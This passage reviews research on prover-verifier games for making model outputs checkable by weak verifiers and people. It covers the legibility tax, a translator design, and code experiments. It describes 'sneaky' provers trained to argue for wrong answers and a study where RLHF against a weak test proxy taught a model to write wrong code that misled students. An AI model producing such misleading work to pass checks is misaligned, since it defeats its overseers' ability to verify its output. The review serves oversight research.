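The verifier in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went similarly with verifiers that had up to about a sixtieth. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one solution gave a father's age in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, while a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these failures. If their explanation is right, a weak checker is useful only within a certain range of ability.

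### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human experiment, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds for each one and could not use paper, a calculator or the internet. The solutions came from the original model, from two stages of correctness-only training, and from the helpful prover after each round. About half of the solutions each person saw were correct. The contractors never learned whether their judgments were right, and none worked for more than four hours. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

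Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. The paper plots these trends but doesn't give the percentages in its text. By the end, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. With correctness-only training, people had become slower and less accurate.

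This is evidence of transfer, because the prover's rewards depended on correctness and the verifier's score, not on human judgments. But the game preserved the original model's legibility without improving it. That model had learned from human-written maths, and training included a small penalty for drifting from the model, so the method may work mainly by keeping a human style. However, training for correctness alone started from the same model with the same penalty and still reduced legibility.

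Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read. Part of the game's advantage could therefore come from optimising less. But that would not easily explain why solutions from later rounds, after more training steps, were both more accurate and easier to judge.

The marking may also exaggerate the harm from correctness-only training. The researchers told people to judge the whole solution but defined a correct solution by its final answer. If they marked people's judgments the same way, anyone who rejected a solution with incoherent reasoning but a correct final answer would have counted as wrong. Late in correctness-only training, the model often produced such solutions.

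The evidence on deceptive solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy on deceptive solutions started fairly high and fell over the rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the fall, but practice can't easily explain it, because practice should have made people better at spotting flaws.

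### Rewarding the score alone

The same pilot tested a simpler method that is closer to using a weak model's rating as a training target. The prover was assigned no role, and its only reward was the verifier's score. The researchers still retrained the verifier between rounds, and it generally became harder to exploit. However, people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. The pilot had only ten contractors and other flaws, so it can't show that the method fails, but it provides no evidence that the method helps people.

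The successful version also needed known answers, both to train the verifier and to decide which solutions fitted each role. For code, a thorough set of tests could serve as the known answers. A verifier trained on known answers is very different from an off-the-shelf model whose perplexity or readability rating is used as the reward. Kirchner and colleagues' result therefore gives some support to training against a weak checker that keeps learning from its mistakes, but hardly any to optimising a fixed proxy.

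### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the correctness-only model. According to OpenAI, the game kept half of the improvement that correctness-only training achieved.

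Evidence of a similar trade-off in newer models is weak. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 strong models but ranked eleventh on this measure of legibility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and legibility, but the rank correlation between the 12 models' overall results is only about −0.17. Roytburg and colleagues did not test people, and they note that legibility to weak models could differ from legibility to humans.

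Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They suggest having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution.

Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then fixed it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it received the right answer and had to argue for a different one. The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, all small models. They tested accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems:

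| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But the design nearly guarantees this, because the prompt tells the faithful translator which answer to give. The loss in the ordinary game was also unusually large, at about 35 percentage points compared with about 20 in the original study. Kim and Lee used different models and changed several details of the training. They acknowledge that having to write a proof without first working through the problem may also have hurt their prover's performance.

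Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples shows why that may not make them easier to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation calculates 126 for the second day, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation takes the same steps and answers 126. A reader has to do the addition to know which answer is right. A single example can't show how common this problem is.

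### Checking an answer and understanding it

Someone can check that a solution is right without understanding how the author found it. For instance, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,633 is 89 × 97 without knowing how to find those factors. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from an explanation of the model's reasoning. They note that legible code can also mean code whose execution people can trace, whose bugs they can find, or whose purpose they can summarise, but their experiment measured only whether people could judge correctness quickly.

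The difference matters when people have to maintain code. A reviewer can run the tests and accept a change without being able to modify it later. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished more of the task and worked faster, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

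After accounting for background knowledge and the type of assistant, Balepur and colleagues found that how well a student's game worked barely helped predict the student's comprehension. Adding it raised the explained variation only from 40 to 42 percent. This shows that working code is poor evidence that the person responsible for it understands it. The result doesn't show that the agent's code was harder to read, since the other students had written or adapted much of theirs themselves.

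### The nearest experiments on code

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to write code that a weak model can check and then tested whether people find that code easier to understand. Each of the closest experiments lacks an essential part.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) applied prover-verifier games to Python programs, but without human readers. GPT-4o generated arguments about whether a program was correct, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini then classified the program as correct or incorrect. The researchers had added a small bug to half of the programs. The best methods made GPT-4o-mini around 11 percent more accurate than when it was trained alone. Because GPT-4o only commented on existing programs, the training could not have made the code more readable.

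Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did test people on optimised code, but their proxy was a pair of tests rather than a weak model. They had noticed that students usually judged a program by writing a few simple tests, so their proxy accepted a program if it passed the two simplest tests available for the problem. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another.

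They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to satisfy this proxy. Ten students judged programs from before and after the training, with ten minutes for each program and the option of running their own tests. People accepted more of the programs after training, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct:

| Human judgments | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments overall | 31.3% | 45.7% |
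| Wrong programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Nine of the ten students made more mistakes after the training, though with so few people the increase is only just significant (p = 0.049). The students also spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

The proxy failed because it had the same weaknesses as people. Training produced wrong programs that passed the proxy's simple tests, and many of them passed the students' tests too. A proxy that agrees closely with people can therefore still be a dangerous training target if people's judgments are unreliable. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing every available test, correctness improved and the programs misled people far less often.

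Training on the simple tests also seemed to make the code harder to read. The wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, and the researchers think this led students to rely on tests instead of following the logic. But they did not ask students what the programs did, so the evidence that the code was harder to read comes mostly from the metrics and the students' comments.

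The most encouraging result on code came from a model that learned directly from people's work. In a separate experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, had GPT-4 split faulty programs into smaller functions without changing their outputs on test cases. Like Kim and Lee's translator, GPT-4 was supposed to change only the presentation. It learned from examples of which versions had helped people make repairs, and from their comments on why.

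Thirty programmers spent a total of 177 hours on the study. The less experienced programmers fully repaired 63 percent of the rewritten programs and 30 percent of the originals. For experts, the figures were 90 and 57 percent. GPT-4 predicted with 78 percent accuracy which of two versions would help people more. People who compared the versions without repairing them were right 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing, so asking readers which version looks clearer would have been a poor way to choose training examples.

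The rewrites also made a weaker model, GPT-3.5, better at judging GPT-4's programs, although it was still usually wrong. So changes that help people can also help a weak model. A prover-verifier game for code would depend on changes that help a weak model also helping people, which this experiment did not test.

To test this, researchers could reward a model for passing thorough tests and for scoring well with a weak verifier, and retrain the verifier on deceptive programs. They would then need people to predict the code's output and modify the code, as well as judge whether it is correct. If people only judged correctness, the training could appear to succeed by producing code that they approve quickly but can't safely change.
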